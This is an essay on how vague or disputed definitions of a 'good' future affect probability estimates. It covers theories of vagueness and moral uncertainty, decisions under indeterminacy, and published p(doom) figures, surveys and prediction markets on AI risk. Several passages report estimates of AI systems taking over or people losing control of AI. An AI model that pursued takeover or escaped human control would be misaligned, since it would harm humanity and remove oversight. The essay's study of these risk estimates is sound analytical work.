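Viatopia has a practical advantage for forecasters because people could observe within a few decades whether countries had avoided war and kept their options open, while nobody alive today will see the long-run outcome across the galaxies. But MacAskill offers the list only as a provisional illustration. A footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* gives the exact definition, which is a society whose expected value is at least 50 percent of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The probabilities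 used to calculate expected value are the credences that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would have.

That footnote has both of the original difficulties. It relies on an ideal observer, this time to judge what will happen, and the expected value depends on how good each destination is. Suppose a society is certain to become the common-sense utopia of 100 billion happy people in a single solar system. The society is a viatopia on a view that gives this utopia a value of 0.8, but it falls short of the threshold by a factor of 5,000 on a view that gives it 0.0001. The threshold is precise, but people who disagree about the best future will apply it differently.

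People who favour different futures will agree more often on a society that keeps many futures open than on a single destination, because each of them can see a route from such a society to the future they favour. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because a society can keep a future open without being likely to reach it. One reader of the essay objected that "we" have never agreed on anything of much importance, and that expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian.

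How likely a society is to reach a near-best future also depends on whether reflection leads people to the same conclusions about what is valuable. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is truly valuable and bringing it about. If they are right, a world dictatorship could be a viatopia. If reflection leads people to different conclusions, the outcome under a dictator depends on which ones the dictator reaches, and a society where many groups hold power and can trade looks much more promising.

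## What a probability means when "good" is disputed or vague

Suppose the minister stops asking about ideal observers and asks, in ordinary words, how likely a good outcome is. The system has worked out the probability of each of four futures, and nobody disputes its figures.

| Future | Without the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free and prosperous | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Comfortable but powerless | 0.2 | 0.1 |
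| Benevolent dictatorship | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Extinction | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the second future, people live well and run their private lives, but have no say in how society is run. In the third, they live just as well, but a kind ruler makes their private decisions too. Almost everyone would call the first future good and the last one bad. The probability of a good outcome again depends on where one draws the line between good and bad. How the system should treat the two middle futures depends on why it is unsettled whether they are good.

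### Four ways for "good" to be unsettled

A word is ambiguous if it has two or more meanings. "Good" might mean good for the minister's country or good for everyone, and a prosperous empire could be the first without being the second. Asking the speaker usually settles which is meant, but not if the speaker never drew the distinction. People before Newton called one thing "heavier than" another without distinguishing mass from weight, and *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses which they were talking about. Ambiguity sometimes makes no difference to the probability. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, imagines a word, "hails", and leaves unsettled whether it means heads or tails. The chance that a fair coin lands hails is 0.5 either way.

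A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it is unsettled whether the word applies even when all other facts are known. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams describes someone who remembers exactly what they said to Mary at a party about voting for her. The words were unclear, and the speaker was neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. The speaker already knows everything that happened, so no witness or recording could settle whether they promised.

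Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right. The minister might know exactly what life under the dictatorship would be like, but be unsure whether freedom matters in itself or only because free people tend to be happier. If moral realism is true, this question has an answer that the minister doesn't know.

Two things are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, a donor might be torn between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts. If the two were equally good, an extra penny for one would settle the choice, but it doesn't. The philosopher John Broome thinks such cases are really cases of vagueness, in which it is unsettled which option is better. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, gives two reasons to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. First, there seems to be no exact moment at which it becomes wrong to destroy a developing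 embryo, yet it is hard to say which two values would be incomparable in that case. Second, incomparability has borderline cases of its own. Some people say Michelangelo and Mozart are incomparable in creativity. In a series of imaginary Michelangelos, each slightly less creative than the one before, there is no sharp point at which they stop being incomparable with Mozart and become clearly less creative than him.

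### Weighing moral views

There is a simple formula for moral uncertainty. If C(v) is the credence in moral view v, then

P(good) = Σ C(v) × P(the outcome is good according to v)

where Σ means adding up over all the views. It assumes that exactly one view is right, and that which one it is tells us nothing about which future will happen. Suppose the minister has a credence of 0.6 in a strict view, on which only the free future is good, and 0.4 in a lax view, on which everything except extinction is. The probability of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60 without the policy, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 with it.

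This mixture leaves out how much is at stake on each view. Suppose the difference between a good and a bad outcome is worth 1 point on the strict view and 10 on the lax view, which gives great weight to extinction. The policy raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 on the strict view and lowers it by 0.1 on the lax view. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.06, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.40. So the policy does more expected harm than good, even though it raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.60 to 0.62. If the strict view had the higher stakes instead, the expected gain would far exceed the expected loss, but the probabilities would be the same. This calculation needs a common scale for the two views, and how to match the scales of different moral views is contentious.

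Williams would not use such an average to decide what to do. On this view, only uncertainty about facts, not about values, should affect the decision, so the minister should maximise expected value by the correct standard. That may be what the minister ought to do, but someone who doesn't know the correct standard cannot follow the advice.

The same sum means something different when people disagree with each other. If 60 percent of citizens hold the strict view and 40 percent the lax one, it again gives 0.60, but this is the expected share of citizens who will consider the outcome good. That share may be worth knowing, but none of these citizens would put the chance of a good outcome at 60 percent, since the strict ones put it at 40 percent and the lax ones at 90.

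### Whether value is vague

Dougherty argues that moral words are vague. It seems permissible to save a friend even if a few strangers die as a result, but not if a great many do, and no exact number seems to mark the limit. Saving the friend rather than thirteen strangers might be a borderline case. Similarly, there seems to be no exact minimum number of milliseconds of pleasure that would make up for a broken toe.

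"Good" appears to be vague in the same way. We can imagine a long series of futures between the second and third in the table, where the ruler takes over one more of the million decisions people make about their own lives at each step. It is hard to believe that losing a single decision could make a good future no longer good. But if no step does, and the second future is good, then the dictatorship is good too.

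Williams points out that vagueness would matter morally even if the true moral rules were exact and our words only approximated them, because people make promises and laws in ordinary language. A firm that contracts to install a water pipe "safely" has an obligation as vague as that word. A government's legal duty to seek a good outcome for humanity would be vague in the same way.

These examples show that nobody can find a sharp line between good and bad, but one may still exist. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and their main accounts of vagueness lead to different probabilities.

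### A hidden line

According to epistemicism, every vague word has an exact boundary that we cannot know. Either the benevolent dictatorship is good or it isn't, and a borderline case is just one where we are bound to remain ignorant. The probability of a good outcome is then

P(good) = Σ C(the line is at s) × P(the outcome is on the good side of s)

This has the same form as the formula for moral uncertainty. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.4 that only the free future is on the good side, 0.3 that the first two futures are, and 0.3 that the first three are. The probability of a good outcome is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.61 without the policy and 0.62 with it.

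Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, explains our ignorance of a vague word's boundary by how words get their meanings. The boundary of "heap" depends on how the whole community uses the word, and would move if people used it slightly differently. Someone who guessed the boundary correctly would therefore be right only by luck, and so would not know where it is.

Williams doubts that this explanation works for moral words, citing a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. In it, people on Earth apply "permissible" according to the consequences of actions, while people on an otherwise similar planet apply it according to Kant's moral rules. Visitors from one planet to the other would think they disagreed with the locals about what is permissible, not that the word meant something different there. If such a large difference in usage doesn't change the meaning, a tiny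 one presumably doesn't either, so Williamson's explanation fails. Williams prefers another account, which treats unsettledness as a basic feature of the world and our attitude to borderline cases as ordinary uncertainty.

Dougherty describes two further problems with hidden lines. The first is that some moral facts could never guide anyone. For example, a promise to be on time might require you to pay for a taxi that costs less than $35.41 but not one that costs more, and nobody could discover that limit. The second is that a millisecond of pleasure could make the difference between a right act and a wrong one, which suggests that the difference between right and wrong matters less than we thought. Similarly, if one person's slightly milder headache could turn a bad future into a good one, the probability of a "good" outcome is a weaker guide for the minister to what is worth caring about.

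An exact but unknown boundary for "good" is easier to believe in if morality is part of the structure of the world. Dougherty compares "good" with "orangutan". If orangutans form a natural group with an exact boundary, people can refer to that group without knowing where the boundary lies, and their imprecise use of the word doesn't have to determine it. Only a moral realist can defend an exact boundary for "good" in this way.

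### Every sharpening counts

Supervaluationists deny that any single line is determinately right. A sharpening is one permissible way of making a vague word exact. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every one, and borderline if the sharpenings differ. A line that counts the dictatorship as good but the second future as not good, for example, is not permissible, because people live equally well in both and have more freedom in the second.

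That leaves three sharpenings of "good". For each sharpening s, one adds up the probabilities of the futures that count as good on it:

P(good on s) = Σ P(w), for every future w that is good on s

| Sharpening | What counts as good | Without the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | The free future only | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Middle | The first two futures | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lax | Everything except extinction | 0.9 | 0.8 |

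Without the policy, then, the three sharpenings give three separate probabilities of a good outcome, ranging from 0.4 to 0.9, and none of them gives 0.7, for instance. The policy raises the probability on the strict sharpening, lowers it on the lax one and leaves it unchanged on the middle one. It is therefore unsettled whether the policy makes a good outcome more likely, even though everyone agrees on the chance of every future.

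The ends of the range have a clear meaning. Without the policy, the outcome has a 0.4 chance of being determinately good, a 0.1 chance of being determinately not good, and a 0.5 chance of being borderline. A system that reported only the 0.4 could mislead the minister into thinking that the chance of a bad outcome was 0.6.

*Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (Lawry, 2014) illustrates the two ends with a witness who testifies that a robber was short. If the robber was very short, nobody can object to the statement. If he was very tall, the witness may have committed perjury. For heights in between, people might disagree with the witness but could not call the statement clearly wrong. Similarly, someone who asserts today that the outcome will be good has a 0.4 chance of being right beyond dispute and a 0.9 chance of at least not being clearly wrong.

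The probability that it is true that the outcome is good depends on what one says about truth in borderline cases, so asking for it does not by itself give a single number. Williams shows this with a bower bird that likes blue objects. The bird can peck to the right and create one clearly blue object, or peck to the left and create two borderline ones. Suppose an object is worth 1 point to the bird if it is true that it is blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the bird should peck right. If they are both true and false, as a few logicians think, it should peck left. If truth comes in degrees and each borderline object counts for its degree, the bird should peck left when the two objects are blue to degree 0.6, which gives 1.2 points, but right when they are blue to degree 0.4.

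In the minister's case, the first of these views about truth gives a probability of 0.4 and the second gives 0.9, so a dispute about logic could move the estimate by 50 percentage points. Williams also describes a version of supervaluationism that avoids taking sides. On this version, exactly one sharpening is correct but it is unsettled which one, so the range remains.

### Degrees of truth

The third account does give a single number. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith holds that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, Williams (2011) explains that Smith considers a word vague if applying it to two very similar things always gives claims that are almost equally true. So "This person is bald" becomes slightly less true with each added hair and never jumps from true to false.

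Smith then identifies credence with expected truth value. If T(w) is the degree to which "the outcome is good" is true in future w, the formula is

credence that the outcome is good = Σ P(w) × T(w)

Suppose the claim is true to degree 1 in the free future, 0.6 in the comfortable but powerless one, 0.3 under the dictatorship and 0 after extinction. The credence without the policy is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.61. With the policy it is 0.5 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.62. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh used this kind of average in *Probability measures of Fuzzy events* (1968) to define the probability of a fuzzy event, meaning an event without sharp boundaries.

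Comparing the two policies depends on figures that are hard to justify. The policy adds 0.1 to the probability of the first future and takes 0.1 from each of the next two, so it changes the credence by 0.1 × (1 − the second future's degree − the third's). It raises the credence only if those two degrees add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.9. If the dictatorship were good to degree 0.45 instead of 0.3, the policy would lower the credence, and it is hard to see what could show that 0.3 is right and 0.45 wrong.

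Smith's formula also gives odd results for compound claims. On the usual rules for degrees, the degree of truth of "not good" is 1 minus that of "good", and a claim with "or" is as true as its truer part. "The outcome will be good or not good" is then true to degree 0.6 in the second future and 0.7 in the third. Without the policy, its expected truth value is 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.21 + 0.1 = 0.83, so the system should be only 83 percent confident of it. A supervaluationist would be certain, because the claim is true on every sharpening. An experiment by David Ripley, which Lawry describes, gives the degree account a little support from ordinary speech, though its results were inconclusive. People judged pictures of a circle at various distances from a square, and in borderline cases they were somewhat more willing to agree that the circle both was and wasn't near the square.

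Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, raises several objections to Smith's account. The first concerns two people, Bob and Cam, who both know the exact height of Tek, a borderline tall man. Bob uses "tall" a little more generously than Cam, so it is natural to say that Bob has a higher credence that Tek is tall. But neither is uncertain about any relevant fact, so Smith's formula gives them the same credence, which is the actual degree to which "Tek is tall" is true. Credences should depend on how true each person takes a claim to be, and people can be wrong about that.

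This is a serious problem for an account of what people believe, but less so for the minister, who wants to know what the evidence supports and might welcome a number that doesn't depend on how anyone talks. But someone still has to supply the degrees, and if the system estimates them from how people use "good", the differences between Bob and Cam matter again.

Smith thinks of a credence as the strength of a person's tendency to act as if a claim were true. Keefe also objects that this tendency need not follow degrees of truth. Someone who wants coffee may have no inclination to drink a mixture of coffee and tea, and may not want it any more as the share of coffee rises. Similarly, a citizen who wants a good future might place no value on one that is good to degree 0.3.

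Bets are the usual way to measure exact credences, but they don't work here either. Smith himself says it is irrational to make an ordinary bet on a vague claim, because the bet may never be settled. He also describes bets that pay out in proportion to how true the claim is, but Keefe calls these unworkable because nobody could settle the amount. Keefe concludes that people have many attitudes to borderline cases. Sometimes they partly believe a claim, and sometimes they avoid the question by saying that a colour is "reddish".

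The strongest objection is that the minister cannot tell from a single number whether it comes from uncertainty or from vagueness. A credence of 0.61 could mean a 61 percent chance of a free future and a 39 percent chance of extinction. It could also mean that a future good to degree 0.61 is certain. Few people would consider those prospects interchangeable. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* makes a similar point against Smith with a case in which two rational people have the same preferences and overall degree of belief but make different decisions.

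### Why more evidence does not close the range

A range of probabilities can also come from thin evidence. In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani asks how likely it is that a neighbour has a tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. Nobody could say why their credence should be 0.352 rather than 0.353, but anyone could find out whether the tin is there by looking in the cupboard.

The range in the minister's case is different. Suppose the system learns for certain that the future will be a benevolent dictatorship. The probability of a good outcome is then 0 on the strict and middle sharpenings and 1 on the lax one. Learning the outcome has widened the range from 0.4–0.9 to 0–1.

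The width of the range equals the probability of a borderline outcome, which is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 without the policy. If the system learned which future will happen, there would be a 50 percent chance that the outcome is a clear case and the range shrinks to a single point, and a 50 percent chance that it is borderline and the range widens to run from 0 to 1. The expected width would still be 0.5. Partial evidence can also narrow or widen the range, but if the system's credences are consistent, gathering more evidence does not by itself reduce the expected width.

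A policy can narrow the range by making borderline futures less likely. The minister's policy does this, leaving a range from 0.5 to 0.8, but half of the probability it takes from borderline futures goes to extinction. The minister can also reduce the range to a single number by stating exactly which futures count as good. This replaces the vague question with an exact one, and the answer is useful only if the exact question is the one people care about.

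### Choosing when the ranking is unsettled

Realising that a word is vague is often enough to settle a question about whether it applies, but Dougherty observes that moral cases are different. Someone who wonders whether an orange-red patch is red can stop worrying once they realise that the rules for "red" don't cover it. A person deciding whether to end a pregnancy at nineteen weeks still has to decide, even after concluding that the rules for "permissible" don't cover the case. The minister likewise still has to decide whether to adopt the policy.

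Williams (2014) examines such choices through a story about a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha, who cares only about his own welfare, is about to enter it. The person who comes out, called Omega, will be so changed that whether Omega is Alpha is a borderline case. A broker offers Alpha an investment that would make Omega rich later, but Alpha would have to give up his last party now.

| Choice | Value if Omega is Alpha | Value if Omega is someone else |
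| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had an ordinary 50 percent chance of surviving, the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for rejecting, so he should invest. But here the two columns are sharpenings, and Williams sees no obvious way to combine them. He explores a rule on which Alpha may do anything best on at least one sharpening. Alpha then chooses at random, with the chance of each option equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. Under this rule, the minister may adopt the policy or not.

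The rule can lead to a bad result when there are several choices in a row. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money if Alpha cancels the contract. Cancelling is best if Omega is someone else. If Alpha invests based on one sharpening and then cancels based on the other, he loses half his money for nothing on both sharpenings. A minister could make the same mistake by launching an expensive policy based on the strict sharpening and then scrapping it based on the lax one. To avoid this, Williams proposes dropping the sharpenings on which each choice was wrong before making the next.

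The philosopher Adam Elga found a harder case. Alpha can also take a few dollars, worth 1 point, to wait five minutes and then face the same choice, which he knows he will then make at random. On the first sharpening, where Omega is Alpha, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 from investing now. On the second, where Omega is not Alpha, waiting is worth −94, less than the −90 from rejecting now. The rule therefore forbids waiting, even though waiting looks obviously right and Williams agrees that Alpha should do it. One reply is that Alpha can decide now what to do after the delay. Waiting and then investing is worth 101 on the first sharpening, and waiting and then rejecting is worth −89 on the second, so waiting is better on both. But real people cannot plan for everything that might happen during the delay.

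In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams argues that people in such cases have to make up their minds. Someone who votes for Mary because of the borderline promise thereby judges that such words count as a promise, and resolves to treat similar words the same way in future. A critic who says this was wrong has to take a side on the same unsettled question, so no one can condemn the choice while staying neutral. The choice may still feel uncomfortable, because the person could just as easily have decided the opposite. That is a reason to prefer an option that is permissible on every sharpening, if there is one.

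Bales (2017) shows in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* that this kind of rule permits too much. We can adapt Bales's counterexample to the minister's case by adding a rival policy that gives the four futures chances of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Option | Strict | Middle | Lax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The original policy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
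| The rival policy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

No option is best on every sharpening. The rival policy ties for best on the lax sharpening, so Williams's rule allows it. But having no policy is just as good on that sharpening and better on the other two, so choosing the rival would be absurd. Bales's counterexample also works against a view he finds in Susanna Rinard's work, that there is no fact about whether such an option is worth choosing. The minister clearly should not choose the rival, so there is a fact in this case.

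The obvious repair is to rule out an option if another is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one, but this still permits some bad compromises. Bales imagines Bertha, who will enter the Cabinet in a week. She can take $100 now, give $1,000 to the person who comes out, or split the money, with $50.01 going to her now and $50.01 to that person. The rule allows splitting because it beats each alternative on one sharpening. Compared with taking the $100, splitting gives Bertha 2 cents more if she is the person who comes out and $49.99 less if she isn't, and the possible gain hardly justifies the possible loss.

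Bales therefore suggests adding up each option's desirability across the sharpenings, weighting some more heavily if they deserve it. If we measure desirability by the probability of a good outcome and weight the three sharpenings equally, the minister's original policy and having no policy both score 1.9. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, they score 0.62 and 0.61, as on Smith's account. The policy scores higher whenever the strict sharpening has more weight than the lax one. This method doesn't require truth to come in degrees, but it needs weights that are just as hard to justify.

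Bales also considers a more cautious rule, which excludes options that are beaten in this way and also options that are best on no sharpening. The two approaches treat compromises differently. Suppose only the strict and lax sharpenings are permissible, and a milder version of the policy gives a probability of 0.48 on the first and 0.88 on the second. It is best on neither, so the cautious rule forbids it, as does Williams's. Adding up the scores favours it, since its total is 1.36, against 1.30 each for the full policy and no policy. Bales leaves the choice between the two approaches open, but the compromise seems reasonable here, because it falls only 2 percentage points short of the best option on each sharpening, while each of the others falls 10 points short on one of them.

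## How wording changes the number, and how to write a question that can be settled

Researchers have asked the same people, or similar groups, differently worded questions about how badly things might go with AI. The published estimates give some idea of how much a definition changes a real forecaster's answer. The minister's tables could not show this because their figures were invented.

### One forecaster on one day

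In 2023 Christiano published his best guesses about several bad outcomes, including a 22 percent chance of a takeover by AI systems. For the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, he gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. These three outcomes overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together. The figures come from four groups of futures that do not overlap.

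| Group of futures | Takeover | Most people die | Future damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over and most people die within ten years | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| AI takes over, but most people do not die in that time | 11% | | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | | 9% | 9% |
| The future is damaged in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | | | 15% |
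| Total | 22% | 20% | 46% |

A journalist could report any of these totals as Christiano's p(doom). His view of the future is the same throughout, but one total is 20 percent and another is 46 percent because they answer different questions.

Christiano warned that the figures were rough. He might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, so the gap between 22 and 20 means little. The gap between 20 and 46 is more meaningful, because the damaged futures counted in the 46 percent include all those in which most people die. That figure must stay the larger of the two, however much his estimates vary.

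Even this careful list left some ambiguity. Readers had to ask whether "most humans" meant more than half (it did). Christiano also gave a 50 percent chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody made any effort to prevent it, compared with 15 percent as things stood. But he called "no effort" seriously ambiguous, since it is hard to separate government policy from the precautions that companies take anyway. The minister's question is ambiguous in the same way, because "without the policy" could mean that the government does nothing or that it does whatever it would otherwise have done.

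News reports can blur such distinctions. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now believes there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI for good, with catastrophic results. The headline is about extinction, but loss of control is closer to his category of takeover, and in 2023 he thought most people would survive the first ten years in about half of those cases. The same month, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported an estimate for a much narrower outcome, which readers could easily mistake for the same warning.

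### What surveys of AI researchers show

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey, 15 percent took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a 2024 survey with results "coming soon", so the 2023 figures below are the latest the group has reported in detail.

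Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Everyone also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run impacts of AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

| What respondents estimated the chance of | Median |
| --- | --- |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 10% |
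| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, with extinction as the example | 5% |

Extinction from an inability to control AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Adding a 100-year limit should either lower the probability or leave it unchanged, and the median stayed the same. Many people answer in round numbers, which can hide smaller differences.

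AI Impacts sees the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust, and they do show that the typical respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of something like extinction on every wording. The median was also 5 percent among people who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, so the result is not explained by worried people being more likely to take part. But a minister comparing two policies may need to detect a difference of a few percentage points, and a change in wording alone can shift the estimate by that much.

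The five-step scale also measures AI's impact on humanity rather than how good the future will be. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* quotes the question, which tells respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist and asks them to judge its overall impact on humanity. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An impact is a difference between two futures, so AI could have a good impact even if the future is bad, provided the future without AI would have been worse. The 68 percent of respondents who thought good impacts more likely than bad ones were therefore not quite saying that the future will probably be good. Nearly half of them also gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 percent.

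Wording had its largest effect on a question about dates. The combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Some of the gap may have arisen because the researchers had respondents think about particular jobs, such as surgeon, before asking about all occupations. A gap of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The form of the answer mattered too. People who named a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

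The number can depend on who is asked as well as on the wording. At an event in February 2026, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the usual median in the AI Impacts surveys. The question did not restrict the cause to AI, but the choice of respondents probably explains much of the difference.

### Catastrophe and extinction

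The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked separately about catastrophe and extinction in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median estimates for 2100:

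| Group and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, any cause | 9% | 1% |
| Experts, any cause | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% |

Asking about catastrophe instead of extinction made the median estimate three to nine times as high. People also disagreed widely on the same question, with the middle 90 percent of individual estimates for extinction from AI ranging from almost zero to 37 percent.

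The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, with an even larger gap between the estimated chances of a serious accident and a global catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, the median by 2050 was 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. The same panel's estimate for "an AI disaster by 2050" could therefore be 62 percent or as low as 1 percent, depending on what counts as a disaster and how fast AI is assumed to progress.

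### A market nobody can settle

A prediction market lets people bet on a question, and its prices serve as probabilities. Yudkowsky set up one called *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* on Manifold, a site that uses play money. Its definition of "okay" is unusually demanding. The outcome must achieve at least 20 percent of the greatest value humanity could have attained, as judged by coherent extrapolated volition, and existing humans must not die or suffer any other awful fate.

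Traders bet on *why* the outcome is okay, assuming that it is. The leading answer, at 17 percent, is that a simple approach works, such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being nice. The prices of all the answers add up to roughly 100 percent, and would even if an okay outcome were almost impossible. The 17 percent is therefore not the overall chance of reaching an okay outcome that way.

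Probably nothing could settle the bets. Someone would have to know the greatest attainable value, which depends on a process of reflection that nobody can carry out. The market closes in 2200, before any spacecraft could cross even our own galaxy. If the outcome is not okay, no answer wins, and there may be nobody left to pay. Traders who expect no settlement can profit only by selling to other traders at a higher price, so the prices may mostly reflect what traders expect each other to believe.

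The ban on death also causes problems. Everyone alive today would normally be dead by 2200, and it is unclear whether one fatal accident would make the outcome not okay. One of the listed answers, that civilisation crashes and a wiser one replaces it, is explicitly excepted and counts as okay even if many current humans die, so whether a given number of deaths is acceptable depends on which answer it falls under.

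Readers also objected to the 20 percent line. One asked why 20 percent of the attainable value should count as okay but 0.00002 percent should not. If value is proportional to resources and 20 billion galaxies are within reach, 0.00002 percent is still 4,000 galaxies. Another reader thought it misleading to warn that AI will probably end badly for humans while counting hundreds of flourishing galaxies as a bad end. One reply was that 0.00002 percent is a million times less than 20 percent, and seems like plenty only because people cannot picture either amount. That follows if value keeps growing in proportion to resources, which people dispute. Another reply was that the line is "arbitrary and personal". That seems right, and it means that the probability of an "okay" outcome depends partly on where one person chose to draw the line.

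Where a question draws the line between good and bad outcomes can affect the estimate more than any disagreement about the facts. Someone who expects AI to leave humanity the Solar System and take everything else could consistently put the chance of doom at 20 percent and the chance of existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, at over 90 percent.

### The clarity test

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a clarity test for questions like these. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future could answer it without making any further judgement. "Will unemployment be high next year?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to decide what counts as high. "Will the statistics office's first published unemployment rate for December 2027 be above 6.0 percent?" passes.

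Yudkowsky's market fails the test because a clairvoyant who knew the position of every atom would still need a way to measure value. The clairvoyant's knowledge has to exclude moral facts, even if moral realism is true, because the test is meant to identify questions that people can settle, and nobody can look up a moral fact.

Forecasters don't have a clairvoyant, so they also need resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether a question has come out yes or no. Good criteria define the terms, set exact thresholds and a deadline, and name a source for the answer. The clarity test alone is not enough for a question about human extinction. A clairvoyant could say whether any humans are left, but a person who bets on extinction can never collect, and a forecaster who always gives it a probability of zero will have a perfect record for as long as anyone is alive to check.

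One proposal estimates a person's p(doom) without needing a question that can be settled. It asks them to imagine a genie offering to decide the world's fate by spinning a wheel with a known chance of doom. Someone who would accept the wheel at 9 percent but refuse it at 11 percent has a p(doom) of about 10 percent. This is a good way to find out what people believe, but it can't show whether they are right, and they still have to decide what counts as doom.

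Precise criteria can also exclude events that a question seems to cover. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Many people would call that a restriction, but the suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

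Even a question about one number in one publication can be unclear. Traders on Manifold bet on whether the median chance of extremely bad outcomes would be above 5 percent in the "next" AI Impacts survey. As the deadline approached, one trader asked whether "next" meant the 2023 edition, which was already out, or the unpublished 2024 one. The market's creator chose the 2024 edition and extended the deadline. If the creator had chosen the 2023 edition, the market would have resolved to no, because that edition's median was exactly 5 percent.

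### Checking questions automatically

AI systems can now catch many of these faults. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents turn news articles and written explanations of company revenue forecasts into 14,073 draft questions, of which 1,499 survived a series of checks. The check for ambiguity covers these points:

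- The question defines all its key terms or links to a definition.
- Dates include a year and a time zone.
- Thresholds are exact, so that "at least 50 percent" and "more than 50 percent" cannot be confused.
- No technicality could produce an answer that goes against the spirit of the question.
- Ten people who looked at the question and its source would broadly agree on the answer.

An agent rates each question as bad, meh, good or great, and only the great ones pass. An expert later tried to settle 100 of the surviving questions and had to cancel three because the data were unavailable. A government shutdown caused one of these failures, and in the other two the named source did not publish the figure. From these results, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of their questions are unusable, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the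 questions. With only three failures, the true rate could be from 1 to 8 percent, so the system may be no better than Metaculus, but it is at least competitive.

The minister's question would fail nearly every item on the list. The system could rewrite it, but its instructions suit a forecasting tournament better than a government. They recommend replacing a broad event with a specific part of it. For example, "Will China and Taiwan go to war?" becomes a question about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. That is much easier to settle, but it leaves out a naval blockade. The instructions also recommend setting numerical thresholds where the answer is most uncertain, because such questions better separate good forecasters from bad ones. A minister needs the threshold set where the difference matters to people, even if that makes the answer nearly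 certain.

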